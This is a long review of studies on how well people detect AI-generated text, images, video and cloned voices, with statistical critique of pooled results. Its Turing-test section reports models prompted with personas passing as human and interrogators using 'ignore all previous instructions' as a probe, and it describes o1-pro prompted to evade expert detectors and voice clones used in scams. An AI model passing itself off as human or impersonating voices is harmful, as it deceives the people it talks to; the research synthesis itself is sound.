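Before the survey, the researchers predicted that text would be the easiest to detect and images the hardest. They were right about images, but text was no easier than voices. They suggest this was because GPT-3 could finish an article in many acceptable ways, while the speech system had to speak fixed words with believable pitch and rhythm. GPT-3 was also a much larger model, trained on much more data. If this explanation is right, the ranking of channels in 2022 reflected how much developers had invested in each kind of generator, and it could change as speech systems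 caught up.

The faces came from an earlier study, which had removed synthetic images with obvious faults and paired each remaining one with the most similar photograph from StyleGAN2's training set. This made the test hard, which may explain why accuracy fell below 50%. *What You See Is Not What You Get Anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) describes a far larger image study, with 50,444 participants, in which people recognised 76% of synthetic images and 74% of authentic ones. The synthetic images came from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly and included full-figure shots and group scenes as well as portraits.

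### A simulated news feed

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tried to simulate scrolling through social media. They asked 1,276 people in North America to go through the items at their normal browsing speed, gave them no feedback and did not tell them how many were fake. The clips lasted five or six seconds and showed or played one person speaking. The fakes came from publicly available generators released before 2024.

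Overall accuracy was 51.2%. It was 49.4% for still images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for sound alone and 54.5% for video with sound. Participants correctly judged 64.6% of authentic items and 38.8% of synthetic ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1 and a criterion of about 0.3.

These figures are much lower than those from the presidential speeches, where accuracy on video with sound was 74% even with synthetic voices. Cooke and colleagues attribute the difference to browsing conditions. Clip length may matter as much, since the speeches lasted about four times as long. Familiarity may matter as much too, because Cooke's team deliberately avoided recognisable contexts.

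#### Single and combined channels

The channels contained different clips, so the most useful comparison is between two groups that saw the same 30 clips, one with sound and one without. Accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without, a gain of about 5 points, compared with 12 for the presidential speeches in 2023.

The sound in these 30 clips was probably all authentic. The full set of clips with sound contained 15 authentic clips, 15 with a synthetic picture over authentic sound, and 8 with synthetic picture and sound. Participants scored 43.4% on the partly fake clips and 49% on the fully fake ones, so an overall accuracy of 54.5% implies about 68.5% on the authentic clips. The average of 68.5% and 43.4% matches the 55.9% reported for the 30 shared clips, which suggests that this set left out the fully fake ones. If so, the soundtracks contained no traces of a generator, and the improvement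 supports the idea that viewers use how well the voice matches the lips.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that fakes are harder to detect when only one channel is synthetic, because there are fewer faults to find. The evidence for this is weak because the study compares 15 clips with 8 different ones, and its statistical test treats thousands of judgments of those 23 clips as independent.

The answer format is also a problem. For clips with sound, participants chose between "all authentic", "only the picture synthetic", "only the sound synthetic" and "both synthetic", but Cooke and colleagues do not explain whether they had to pick exactly the right option. If they did, a viewer who noticed a fake face and assumed the voice was fake too would be wrong on a partly fake clip and right on a fully fake one, which could create the gap without any difference in detection. Exact scoring would also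 mean that guessing was right only 25% of the time on these clips, so the benefit of sound would be larger than it looks. In the study by Pasternak and colleagues, hearing participants caught the two kinds of fake about equally often.

#### Languages and faces

Accuracy was 54.5% for clips in a language the participant spoke fluently and 51.3% for clips in a foreign one. The gap was 3 percentage points for sound alone, 4.5 for video with sound and 2.5 for silent video. The gap in silent video is surprising, although viewers may read lips better in their own language. Another explanation is that the English clips were easier. Only 75 participants reported being fluent in a second language, so for nearly everyone the comparison was between English clips and a different set of clips in other languages.

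Among still images, accuracy was 46.6% for human faces, 49.9% for food, 51.7% for animals and 54.7% for landscapes. Cooke and colleagues suggest that people see a face as a whole and therefore overlook faults in its details. Faces remained harder to judge after the researchers accounted for the type of generator. However, the authentic faces again came from the collection used to train StyleGAN's face models, and the authentic images in the other categories were not matched as closely to the synthetic ones.

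Older participants did worse in every medium, and the decline with age was steepest when there was sound. People who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, while those who said they were unfamiliar scored 51.1%.

### How long people take to judge each channel

A smaller study by Yue Liu (2026), *Human Cognitive Processing Strategies in the Detection of AI-Generated Synthetic Media*, also measured speed. Liu asked 57 students on an introductory IT course to judge news articles, images and videos. They took an average of 32 seconds per article, 14 per image and 12 per video. Accuracy was 74% for video, 72% for articles and 68% for images. The students had received training on signs of fakery beforehand, which may partly explain why they did much better than participants in the larger surveys.

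Yue Liu interprets the times as a difference in mental effort, with people judging video quickly and intuitively while analyzing text deliberately. But articles take time to read regardless of effort, and the study did not measure effort separately. The accuracy ranking is also uncertain, because each student judged only four items of each kind and scores varied widely between students. Each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, which is more than the difference between video and text.

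### What a pooled average of 55% means

The broadest pooled review, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), combined 137 results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. It defines "deepfake" broadly, to include text. Of the 137 results, 67 were accuracy rates.

| Channel | Number of results | Pooled accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
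| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Still images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%. The preprint *As good as chance* describes this performance as "consistently at chance level". The published abstract states more cautiously that detection was "not significantly above chance".

The second wording is correct, because the interval is the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data. For sound, that range includes average accuracies of both 40% and 80%. To show that people are guessing, a review would need a narrow interval around 50%, such as 48% to 52%. Diel and colleagues' data rule out neither guessing nor moderately good detection.

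The intervals are also too wide to rank the channels. Sound is 10 points ahead of text, but if the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −17 to +37 points.

Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 51 experiments on still faces with 13,197 participants. They found 56.1% accuracy and concluded that people do better than chance. Diel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from an overall figure less than a point lower, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the width of the interval around the estimate. In practice, both figures mean that people get slightly more than half of the items right.

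#### Why the average hides easy and hard items

The width of the overall interval also gives a rough idea of how much the studies disagree. It extends 6.6 points on either side of the average, so the standard error is about 3.4 points. If the 67 results count about equally, the standard deviation between them is 3.4 × √67, or about 28 points. If participants had been guessing in every study, large studies would all have found accuracy close to 50%, so the average of 55.5% must combine studies in which people did very well with studies in which they did very badly.

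Averages can also hide variation within a single study. If people are right about 90% of the time on crude fakes and 12% of the time on good ones, their average on a test with equal numbers of each is 51%. They are not guessing, though, because they are confidently fooled by the good ones. Participants in an experiment by Högemann and colleagues caught 63.7% of AI-generated images overall but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev. A pooled average depends on the mixture of fakes that researchers happened to test, so it cannot predict how well people will detect a particular fake.

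Diel and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.64, which they convert to a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake and describe as below chance. The 39% looks like a hit rate and is almost identical to the 38.8% that Cooke and colleagues found for synthetic items. But a hit rate of 39% is below chance only if the false alarm rate is higher. In Cooke and colleagues' survey the false alarm rate was 35.4%, so people did slightly better than guessing and were reluctant to answer "fake". Diel and colleagues' pooled d′ values did not differ significantly from zero, which fits this pattern better than the idea that people are systematically wrong.

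### Small samples in the newest review

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026, after the searches for Diel and colleagues' review. The studies were too different to pool, so Ramos calculated an interval for each of 34 accuracy estimates and counted how many intervals were entirely above 50%. These included the intervals for all three voice estimates and three of the seven image estimates, but only two of the 24 text estimates. The review includes no video studies.

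Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size for each interval, which matters a great deal for small studies. With n raters, this kind of interval lies entirely above 50% only if accuracy is higher than

50% + 98/√n percentage points

A study with 294 raters therefore needs an accuracy of about 56%, one with 20 raters needs 72%, and one with two raters needs 119%, which is impossible. Two of the studies had only two raters, so neither could count as evidence that people can detect AI text, however accurate the raters were. In one, both poetry critics identified the AI-generated poem. In the other, the two readers of applications to a physical therapy programme were right 97% and 99% of the time.

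When each rater judges many items, the number of raters is too small to use as the sample size, but the number of judgments can be too large. If two people judge 50 statements each and get 98% right, an interval based on the 100 judgments runs from about 93% to 99%. That is a fair estimate of how good those two people are, but it is far too narrow for readers in general, since another pair might do much worse. A better analysis would estimate the variation between raters and between items separately. Ramos would have needed the individual responses to do this, but most of the studies reported only one overall percentage.

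This affects text more than the other channels. Of the 21 text studies, 12 had 21 raters or fewer and so needed an accuracy above 71% to count, while the three voice studies had 36, 50 and 294 raters. Many of those 12 text studies were small because they needed scarce specialists to judge professional documents, such as surgeons to read research abstracts.

Synthetic text is still hard to detect in the larger studies. Of the five text studies with more than 100 raters, only one found accuracy clearly above chance, with 576 Hungarian readers judging narrative texts correctly 66% of the time. The tally of 2 in 24 exaggerates the difference between text and voice, but some of that difference is probably real.

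Ramos also screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results, sorted by relevance, and searched only one database, which may miss recent computer science papers. Accuracy can be reliably above 50% and still too low to be useful. One of the three voice studies that count as above chance concluded that people are "poorly equipped" to identify voice clones.

### Where text and voice rank

| Source | Text | Sound alone | Still images | Video |
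|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues (range over countries) | 51.5–54.5% | 50.6–59.2% | 45.9–49.9% | not tested |
| Cooke and colleagues | not tested | 53.7% | 49.4% | 50.7% silent, 54.5% with sound |
| Yue Liu | 72% | not tested | 68% | 74% |
| Diel and colleagues | 52.0% | 62.1% | 53.2% | 57.3% |
| Ramos (estimates clearly above 50%) | 2 of 24 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 7 | none included |

Leaving still images aside, synthetic text is usually the hardest to detect. It ranked last in the pooled accuracies, in Ramos's count and in the experiments on presidential speeches. The main exception is the survey by Frank and colleagues, in which American and Chinese participants did about a point worse on voices than on text. A short, fluent text may contain nothing that distinguishes it from human writing.

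Text is also easier to judge when other media accompany it. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), participants rated how likely social media posts were to be AI-generated. Their d′ was 0.87 for posts with only text and 2.83 for posts with text and visuals, equivalent to about 67% and 92% accuracy on an even mix of human-made and AI-generated posts. Participants generally identified a post as AI-generated when its words and picture didn't match. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that content combining video, sound and text seems easier to detect than text or sound alone.

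People may also be becoming less suspicious of text relative to pictures. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises an International Panel on the Information Environment review of 24 publications with 33,801 participants. In more recent studies, participants found AI-generated text more accurate and credible, while scepticism towards AI-made visuals had grown. These studies measured belief rather than detection, so the change could be entirely in the criterion (how readily people judge content to be fake).

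The reviews' findings differ most on voice. It has the highest pooled detection accuracy in Diel and colleagues' review and the best record in Ramos's, but Somoray and colleagues write that people tend to be very poor at detecting audio deepfakes. Their claim rests on a single study. Only one of the 30 publications they reviewed used sound alone, and nearly three quarters used video with sound.

Somoray and colleagues describe the evidence comparing video with audio, which consists of two studies, as mixed. In one, about a third of amateur-made voice fakes sounded at least vaguely like the target, but none were convincing once video was added. The other found no significant difference in how accurate people thought audio and video fakes were. Neither study measured how well people can tell real recordings from fakes.

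Results for voice disagree partly because the speech generators differ in quality. In Frank and colleagues' survey, poor German speech synthesis alone raised detection accuracy by 8 points. In a review with eight results for sound, two or three from weak systems can change the ranking of the channels.

Results also depend on what a study measures. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. That study measured whether a clone sounds like a particular person, but a listener could accept the likeness and still hear that a machine produced the speech. The voice studies in Ramos's review mostly tested whether listeners could recognize machine-generated speech, which is why voice can look like the easiest channel for detection in one summary and a serious impersonation risk in another.

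## Experiments with text alone

Synthetic content was hardest to detect in text in most of those comparisons. Readers have no voice or face to check, so they judge from the wording and from what they know about the subject and the supposed author. Their accuracy depends on the text's length and, even more, on who is reading it.

### What can give a text away

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to read English newspaper and magazine articles, judge whether a person or an AI had written each one, and explain why. Five of the nine were very accurate. The table shows the signals they mentioned most often.

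| Signal | Share of explanations | What the accurate readers associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 53.1% | Overused words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", lists of exactly three items, little variety in length |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Faultless grammar, few dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
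| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound formal and much like the article itself |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, irrelevant detail |

Specific details can also be a clue. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and in 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only one of the five readers noticed the names.

These readers made little use of factual errors as a sign of AI writing, even though language models sometimes invent things. In conversation, an error can instead suggest that the writer is human. Some of the most accurate judges in the chat experiments described below identified the human by something that person did not know.

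Readers may also be poor at noticing when a text doesn't fit its supposed author. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions from a British political debate programme in place of the panellists. A cross-section of the British public judged the imitations more authentic than the panellists' own answers. Herbold told 404 Media that this surprised him because the speakers were so well known. The model's answers may have matched the public's idea of a politician better than unscripted answers do.

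### Why short texts are harder

Most of these signals are only tendencies. People also write "crucial", so a reader needs to see many signals to be confident. A social media post is too short for a formulaic conclusion or a suspicious set of quotations. The slang and typing errors that might suggest a human wrote an article are easy to imitate.

In November 2026, Ventura, Singh, Paik and their co-authors published two experiments in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The 1,122 participants saw pairs of posts about the 2024 American presidential debate and picked the one they thought an AI had probably written. The experiments used 696 posts by social media users and 1,690 generated imitations, according to Crónica Viva's *Usuarios apenas distinguen textos políticos hechos por IA* (2026). Participants were right in 58.6% of comparisons. That corresponds to a d′ of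 0.31, or about 56% accuracy on single posts, which is close to the 58% that Groh and colleagues found for transcripts of presidential speeches.

Accuracy was higher for TikTok posts than for posts on X. Participants tended to attribute negative posts to people and positive ones to AI, which is risky because anyone can ask a model to write a negative post.

Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, criticised the study in SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026). He pointed out that the supposedly human posts could include AI-written text, because the tool that screened out automated accounts is unreliable and real users also write with AI. This would lower the measured accuracy, since a pair of two AI posts has no right answer. The effect is probably modest, because even if a fifth of the "human" posts were AI-written,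 accuracy on the remaining pairs would be only about 61%.

The cue combination formula roughly predicts how much a longer text should help. If each post-length passage provided independent evidence with a d′ of 0.31, an article 30 times as long as a post would have a d′ of 0.31 × √30, or 1.7, and readers would be right about 80% of the time.

Ordinary readers do much worse. The four weaker readers in the study by Russell and colleagues judged articles of up to 1,000 words. They labelled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, a d′ of about 0.1. These readers did not recognise the additional evidence that a longer text contains.

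Short posts also contain signs of machine authorship that people miss. Futurism's *Tongue Tied* describes a test in which an automatic method distinguished posts by freely downloadable models from human posts with 70–80% accuracy. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) combined a classifier's results across users, times and topics and found coordinated campaigns that single messages would not have revealed.

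### Conversations with a hidden partner

In a Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with hidden partners and tries to tell people from machines. The evidence depends partly on what the interrogator chooses to ask.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public Turing test online. The best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, against 66% for human players. In a follow-up, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time, which gives a d′ of 0.34. They could tell the difference, though not well, so the paper's title, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), slightly overstates the result.

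*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) made the test harder to pass. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then picked the human. The 126 students and 158 paid online participants played 1,023 games. Some models received only minimal instructions to pass as human, while others were prompted to adopt the persona of a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, provided a baseline.

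| System | Picked as the human, students | Picked as the human, online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1, minimal instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators correctly identified the person in only 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with the persona. Guessing would have given 50%, so they were noticing a difference between the two partners but misinterpreting it. One was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the person because it "had human vibes". The persona alone doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. GPT-4o never had a persona, so the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o is weak evidence of how the two models compare.

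Interrogators mostly relied on traits that the persona was designed to change. The most common reasons for their verdicts were linguistic style (27%) and how the conversation flowed (23%). They made small talk in 61% of games. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre to see how the partner would react, or tried a known trick such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful.

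### Knowing that the partner may be an AI

All of these interrogators knew that they might be talking to a machine. In a study included in Ramos's review, Kober and colleagues (2026) compared people who had this warning with people who did not. The 21 participants, all women, chatted by text with either an AI or a human experimenter. Accuracy was 85% when participants knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% when they did not. With so few participants, the 95% intervals are wide (about 65% to 95% and 32% to 71%), so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 33 points.

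The warning may only have lowered the criterion for calling a partner AI, if the uninformed women never considered that a partner might be a machine. For this to explain the whole gap, the uninformed women would have had to be just as sensitive as the informed women yet identify only about 4% of the AI partners, assuming that half the partners were AI. Alternatively, the warning may have improved the evidence, because people who suspect a machine can ask it testing questions during the conversation.

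Warning people that bots are present does not always help them identify the bots. The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* describes a 2024 experiment in which people discussed politics with one another and with bots on a private social network, in three rounds of four days each. Participants knew that bots were present, but when asked afterwards which accounts were bots, they were wrong 58% of the time. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) also found poor performance among more than 1,000 people who judged posts in discussion threads.

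### Readers who succeed

Russell and colleagues found their accurate readers partly by luck. Four of the first five people they tested did not use language models for writing, and they did little better than guessing. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth person's, and all four did well.

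Each batch of 60 articles contained 30 from publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and 30 that a model had written with the same titles. On the first batch, which used GPT-4o, the five experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3. They had received no training or feedback. The weaker readers were nearly as confident, averaging 4.0 out of 5 compared with the experts' 4.4, so confidence would have been a poor basis for choosing between the two groups.

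A majority vote of the five experts was wrong on only one of 300 articles over five batches, matching the best commercial classifier in the study. The experts looked for different things, so their mistakes rarely coincided. One concentrated on how natural the quotations sounded, for instance, and another on how well the article flowed. If they had missed AI articles independently, each at their own rate in each batch, the majority would have missed about 1.2 of the 150 AI articles, close to the one it did miss.

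Most professionals in Ramos's review did far worse than these experts. In one study, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In other studies, 60 trainee teachers judging school essays were right 49.9% of the time, and 17 readers of medical school applications were right 56% of the time. Eight experienced peer reviewers struggled to judge research abstracts in shoulder and elbow surgery. Twenty oral and maxillofacial surgeons scored only 54% on full manuscripts of about 2,500 words, so a lack of text cannot explain their low score.

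These professionals know their subjects, but the useful clues concern how language models write. The weaker readers in the study by Russell and colleagues treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to have better grammar than machines, when the opposite is true. Professional documents are even harder to judge because they are supposed to be neutral, grammatical and structured in a fixed way, so an abstract written by a human surgeon already looks a little like AI writing.

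General chatbot use does not seem to be enough to make people good at detecting AI text. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between how often interrogators used chatbots and how accurate they were. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study wrote and edited with language models, which probably taught them what unedited output looks like. But the study had only nine readers, too few to separate the effect of using AI from the effect of being good at writing and editing.

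Ramos's review also describes two poetry critics and two application readers who were almost always right. If each critic had two options, both would have picked out the AI-generated poem by chance a quarter of the time. The application readers provide more convincing evidence because they judged many texts and agreed closely with each other.

### Whether the skill lasts as models change

Russell and colleagues tested their experts on several models and on text written to avoid detection. Having GPT-4o paraphrase its articles made almost no difference to detection. The harder tests used o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model from late 2024, first with ordinary instructions and then with a guide to the clues the experts used and instructions to avoid them. Four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of the articles in both tests.

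The fifth expert caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones. This reader had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both. Another expert, who relied heavily on a list of typical AI words and had never used Claude, caught only 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles. Readers who depend on one kind of clue are vulnerable when a new model's writing lacks it.

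The evidence on practice is mixed. In their 2023 test, Jones and Bergen found that people who had played more games or knew more about language models were more accurate. In their 2025 test, the number of games played mattered among online participants but not among students. Russell and colleagues gave their participants no feedback, so they could not measure how much it would help. They suggest that training could teach each expert the clues the others use. Any list of clues would need regular updating, as the difficulties with Claude and o1-pro show, and the newest model in their study is now about two years old.

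According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Jeff Hancock's team has proposed that developers give AI text an "accent" that readers could recognise without studying the text. This would work only for models whose developers cooperate.

### Authorship and accuracy

Recognising AI writing is a different skill from recognising false statements. In one experiment, people could not easily tell tweets generated by GPT-3 from those by real users, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence can seem more human than actual humans on social media*. When GPT-3 had written the tweets, people were better at recognising true information but worse at spotting false information, apparently because its writing made both more believable.

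The clues that the experts used to identify machine-written text, such as repeated words and uniform quotations, do not show whether an article's claims are correct. A reader can therefore be excellent at detection and poor at fact-checking, or the reverse. Someone who reviews a chatbot's answers already knows that a machine wrote them and needs to check the facts.

Readers can also mistake good writing for good content. Ramos reports that evaluators often rated AI-generated personal statements and manuscripts as better than human ones, and he argues that institutions should stop treating polished prose as evidence of an applicant's suitability. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans AI-generated messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Telling people that an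 AI had written the message did not make it less persuasive.

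## Experiments with voice alone

A voice has pitch, timing, breathing and an accent as well as words, so a listener has more clues than a reader. Some experiments ask listeners whether a person or a machine is speaking. Others play two recordings and ask whether the same person made both. The two tests can give different results, and the second is closer to a scam call from a supposed relative, which relies mainly on sounding like the right person.

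### Judging who is speaking

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, studied both judgments. They recorded 220 Americans and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the fake Biden robocall before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. To test identity, they played 304 people pairs of clips and asked whether the speaker was the same, without telling them that some voices might be artificial.

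The median listener answered "same" for 100% of the genuine pairs from one speaker, 83% of the pairs that matched a speaker with their clone, and 11% of the pairs from two people with similar voices. Barrington and colleagues summarise the figure for clones as about 80%. While 59% of listeners answered "same" for every genuine pair, only 27% did so for every clone pair.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found a lower rate with Sonic 3, a commercial system from Cartesia. Its 1,290 listeners judged a public figure and that person's voice clone to be the same speaker 59% of the time. However, they made the same judgment for only 69% of genuine pairs from one speaker, and for 26% of genuine pairs from different speakers.

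Differences in the recordings probably explain most of the gap between the studies. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded everything for one project through the same web application, while Tang and Groh used excerpts from interviews and podcasts, where the same person can sound quite different between recordings. Relative to genuine pairs, the clones did about equally well in both studies (83 against 100, and 59 against 69).

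### Judging whether a machine is speaking

Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 people and asked whether each voice was real. Listeners were right about 67.4% of the genuine clips and 60.8% of the clones, a d′ of 0.73, so they could tell the two apart somewhat better than chance.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could barely tell clones from the same ElevenLabs service apart from human voices. They compared 40 human voices with 40 clones of those voices and 40 synthetic voices that imitated nobody in particular. Each experiment had 50 British listeners.

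| Voices in the test | Human voices called human | Synthetic voices called human |
|---|---|---|
| Human and generic | 81% | 41% |
| Human and clones | 62% | 58% |
| All three together | 72% | 39% generic, 70% clones |

When the test included only clones and human voices, d′ was 0.10, which could have differed from zero by chance. For generic voices in the combined test, the paper reports a d′ of 2.93, but rates of 72% and 39% imply about 0.9, so the published value is probably a mistake.

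Several choices made Lavan and colleagues' clones harder to detect than those in Barrington and colleagues' study. Lavan and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech, had every voice read a sentence from a set passage, and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings, including the human ones. Barrington and colleagues made their clones from just two answers per speaker and included unscripted speech. In their small follow-up test, median accuracy was 77% on unscripted clips and 57% on scripted ones, which is close to the 52% that Lavan and colleagues found for clones.

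The table also shows that the other voices in a test affect how real a human voice seems. Listeners judged the same 40 human recordings to be real 81% of the time alongside generic voices and 62% of the time alongside clones. A study's false alarm rate therefore depends partly on which fakes it includes.

These results weaken one piece of evidence that synthetic voices are easy to detect. Ramos counted Lavan and colleagues' study among the three voice studies with accuracy clearly above chance. A study with 50 raters needs about 64% accuracy to meet that standard, so this one could have met it only because of the generic voices.

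Listeners did not trust voices less for sounding artificial. Before learning that any of the voices were synthetic, they rated the generic synthetic voices as slightly more trustworthy than the human ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100).

### Older synthetic speech in English and Mandarin

Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested whether 529 people could tell genuine recordings from speech generated by VITS, an openly available text-to-speech system trained on one woman's voice in English and another's in Mandarin. Participants judging single clips correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the genuine recordings, and the two languages were about equally hard. The human AUC was 0.74, and only slightly higher, at 0.76, for people who first heard five labelled fakes.

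Other participants heard the woman and the machine say the same sentence, and they identified the fake 86% of the time. The d′ for single clips, about 1.07, predicts only 78% accuracy on pairs. The extra accuracy probably comes from the matching words, which let listeners compare the two voices syllable by syllable. People who receive a suspicious call have no matching recording to compare it with.

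Mai and colleagues also tested classifiers. Those trained on the same voices and generator as the test recordings separated real from fake perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Those trained on other collections had an AUC of 0.25, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. They often scored genuine recordings as more likely to be fake than the fakes, so reversing their scores would have given 0.75. Listeners did moderately well without training on the particular speaker.

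Averaging the confidence-weighted answers of everyone who heard a clip raised the human AUC to about 0.95. Each clip had at least 13 listeners on average, and the bell-curve model predicts an AUC of about 0.99 if their errors were independent. The actual gain is what seven independent listeners would provide, so many listeners must have misjudged the same clips.

### What changed between 2021 and 2026

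VITS was already an older system when Mai and colleagues used it. A better record of change comes from an online game in which players judge whether English clips are real or fake and learn the answer after each one. Müller, Pizzi and Williams (*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, 2021) ran it with 472 players and 13 generators, and Müller and Choong (*Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 2026) repeated it with 1,768 players and 138 generators.

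| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine clips accepted | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Criterion | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the traces of synthesis as well as before but have become more suspicious of real speech. The last two rows, calculated from their percentages, suggest instead that sensitivity fell and that the shift towards answering "fake" was small. Greater suspicion alone would have raised the hit rate, but players caught slightly fewer fakes.

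The extra false alarms could also have explanations other than growing distrust. The genuine clips came from different collections in the two years, and the 2026 set included recordings from everyday settings. Better fakes may also have made the genuine clips seem less real, as the clones did in Lavan and colleagues' experiment.

Although the overall hit rate is steady, it differs widely between generators. In 2026, players caught 75.4% of fakes from an older family of text-to-speech systems but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. With the same false alarm rate, d′ is 1.05 for the older systems and 0.65 for the commercial ones. The commercial figure is close to the 0.73 from Barrington and colleagues' test of ElevenLabs clones. Listeners can still detect some current commercial voices, but not well enough to rely on a single judgment.

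### Which clips and listeners do better

Accuracy depends most on which system generated the clip. In the 2021 game, players were right 50–60% of the time on clips from two advanced text-to-speech systems and more than 95% of the time on clips from three others. Text-to-speech fooled people much more often than voice conversion did.

Listeners detect synthetic speech better in longer clips, although the effect is hard to see when clip lengths vary little. Mai and colleagues found a gain of less than a point per extra second in clips of 2 to 11 seconds. Barrington and colleagues used clips of about 1 to 53 seconds, and listeners did better on the longer ones. But the unscripted clips were also longer, and the follow-up test could not fully separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech.

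Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. This is sensible, but their experiment did not test it. The voice clones repeated transcripts of what real people had said, whereas a caller using AI would have to come up with replies.

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* describes an experiment by Watson and colleagues in which students told real voices from synthetic ones more accurately when the speech was complex, such as tongue twisters, than when it was simple sentences.

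Native speakers had a small advantage in the 2021 game but no significant one in 2026. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (not the 2021 paper of the same name) tested 54 Spanish and Japanese listeners, who averaged 59% and did better in their own language. The advantage may be disappearing for English, which most speech systems are trained on first, while remaining for other languages.

Older players did worse in 2021, but Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age. The ages they plotted stop at 49, so their result provides little evidence about the older people whom phone scammers often target.

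Knowing the speaker may not help listeners detect a clone, even though they can compare the voice with their memory of it. When Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a professor whom their participants knew, people recognised the clone as fake only 37% of the time, according to the same review. Tang and Groh cite research showing that people are less likely to mistake two recordings of a familiar speaker for two different people. The same tolerance for variation may lead them to accept a clone of a familiar voice.

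Clips that mix real and synthetic speech are especially hard to detect. In *Partial Fake Speech Attacks in the Real World Using Deepfake Audio* (Alali and Theodorakopoulos, 2024), people recognised them only 16% of the time, while guessing among the three possible answers ("real", "fake" or "partially fake") would have been right a third of the time. When only a few words in a genuine recording are fake, most of the evidence still points to "real". *An RFP dataset for Real, Fake, and Partially fake audio detection* (AlAli and Theodorakopoulos, 2024) found that classifiers also make markedly more errors on such clips than on entirely fake ones.

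### What listeners listen for

The cues that people report fall into four groups, according to the review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*

| Group | Examples | Evidence on whether it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Recording artifacts | Background noise, echo, sound quality | Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of background noise on performance |
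| Inflection | Emotion, intonation, monotony | The best and worst listeners both relied on it heavily |
| Pronunciation | Accents, mispronunciations, "um", stutters | Synthetic voices can reproduce hesitations written into a script |
| Rhythm | Pace, pauses, breathing | The best listeners mentioned pace more often, and the worst relied more on breathing |

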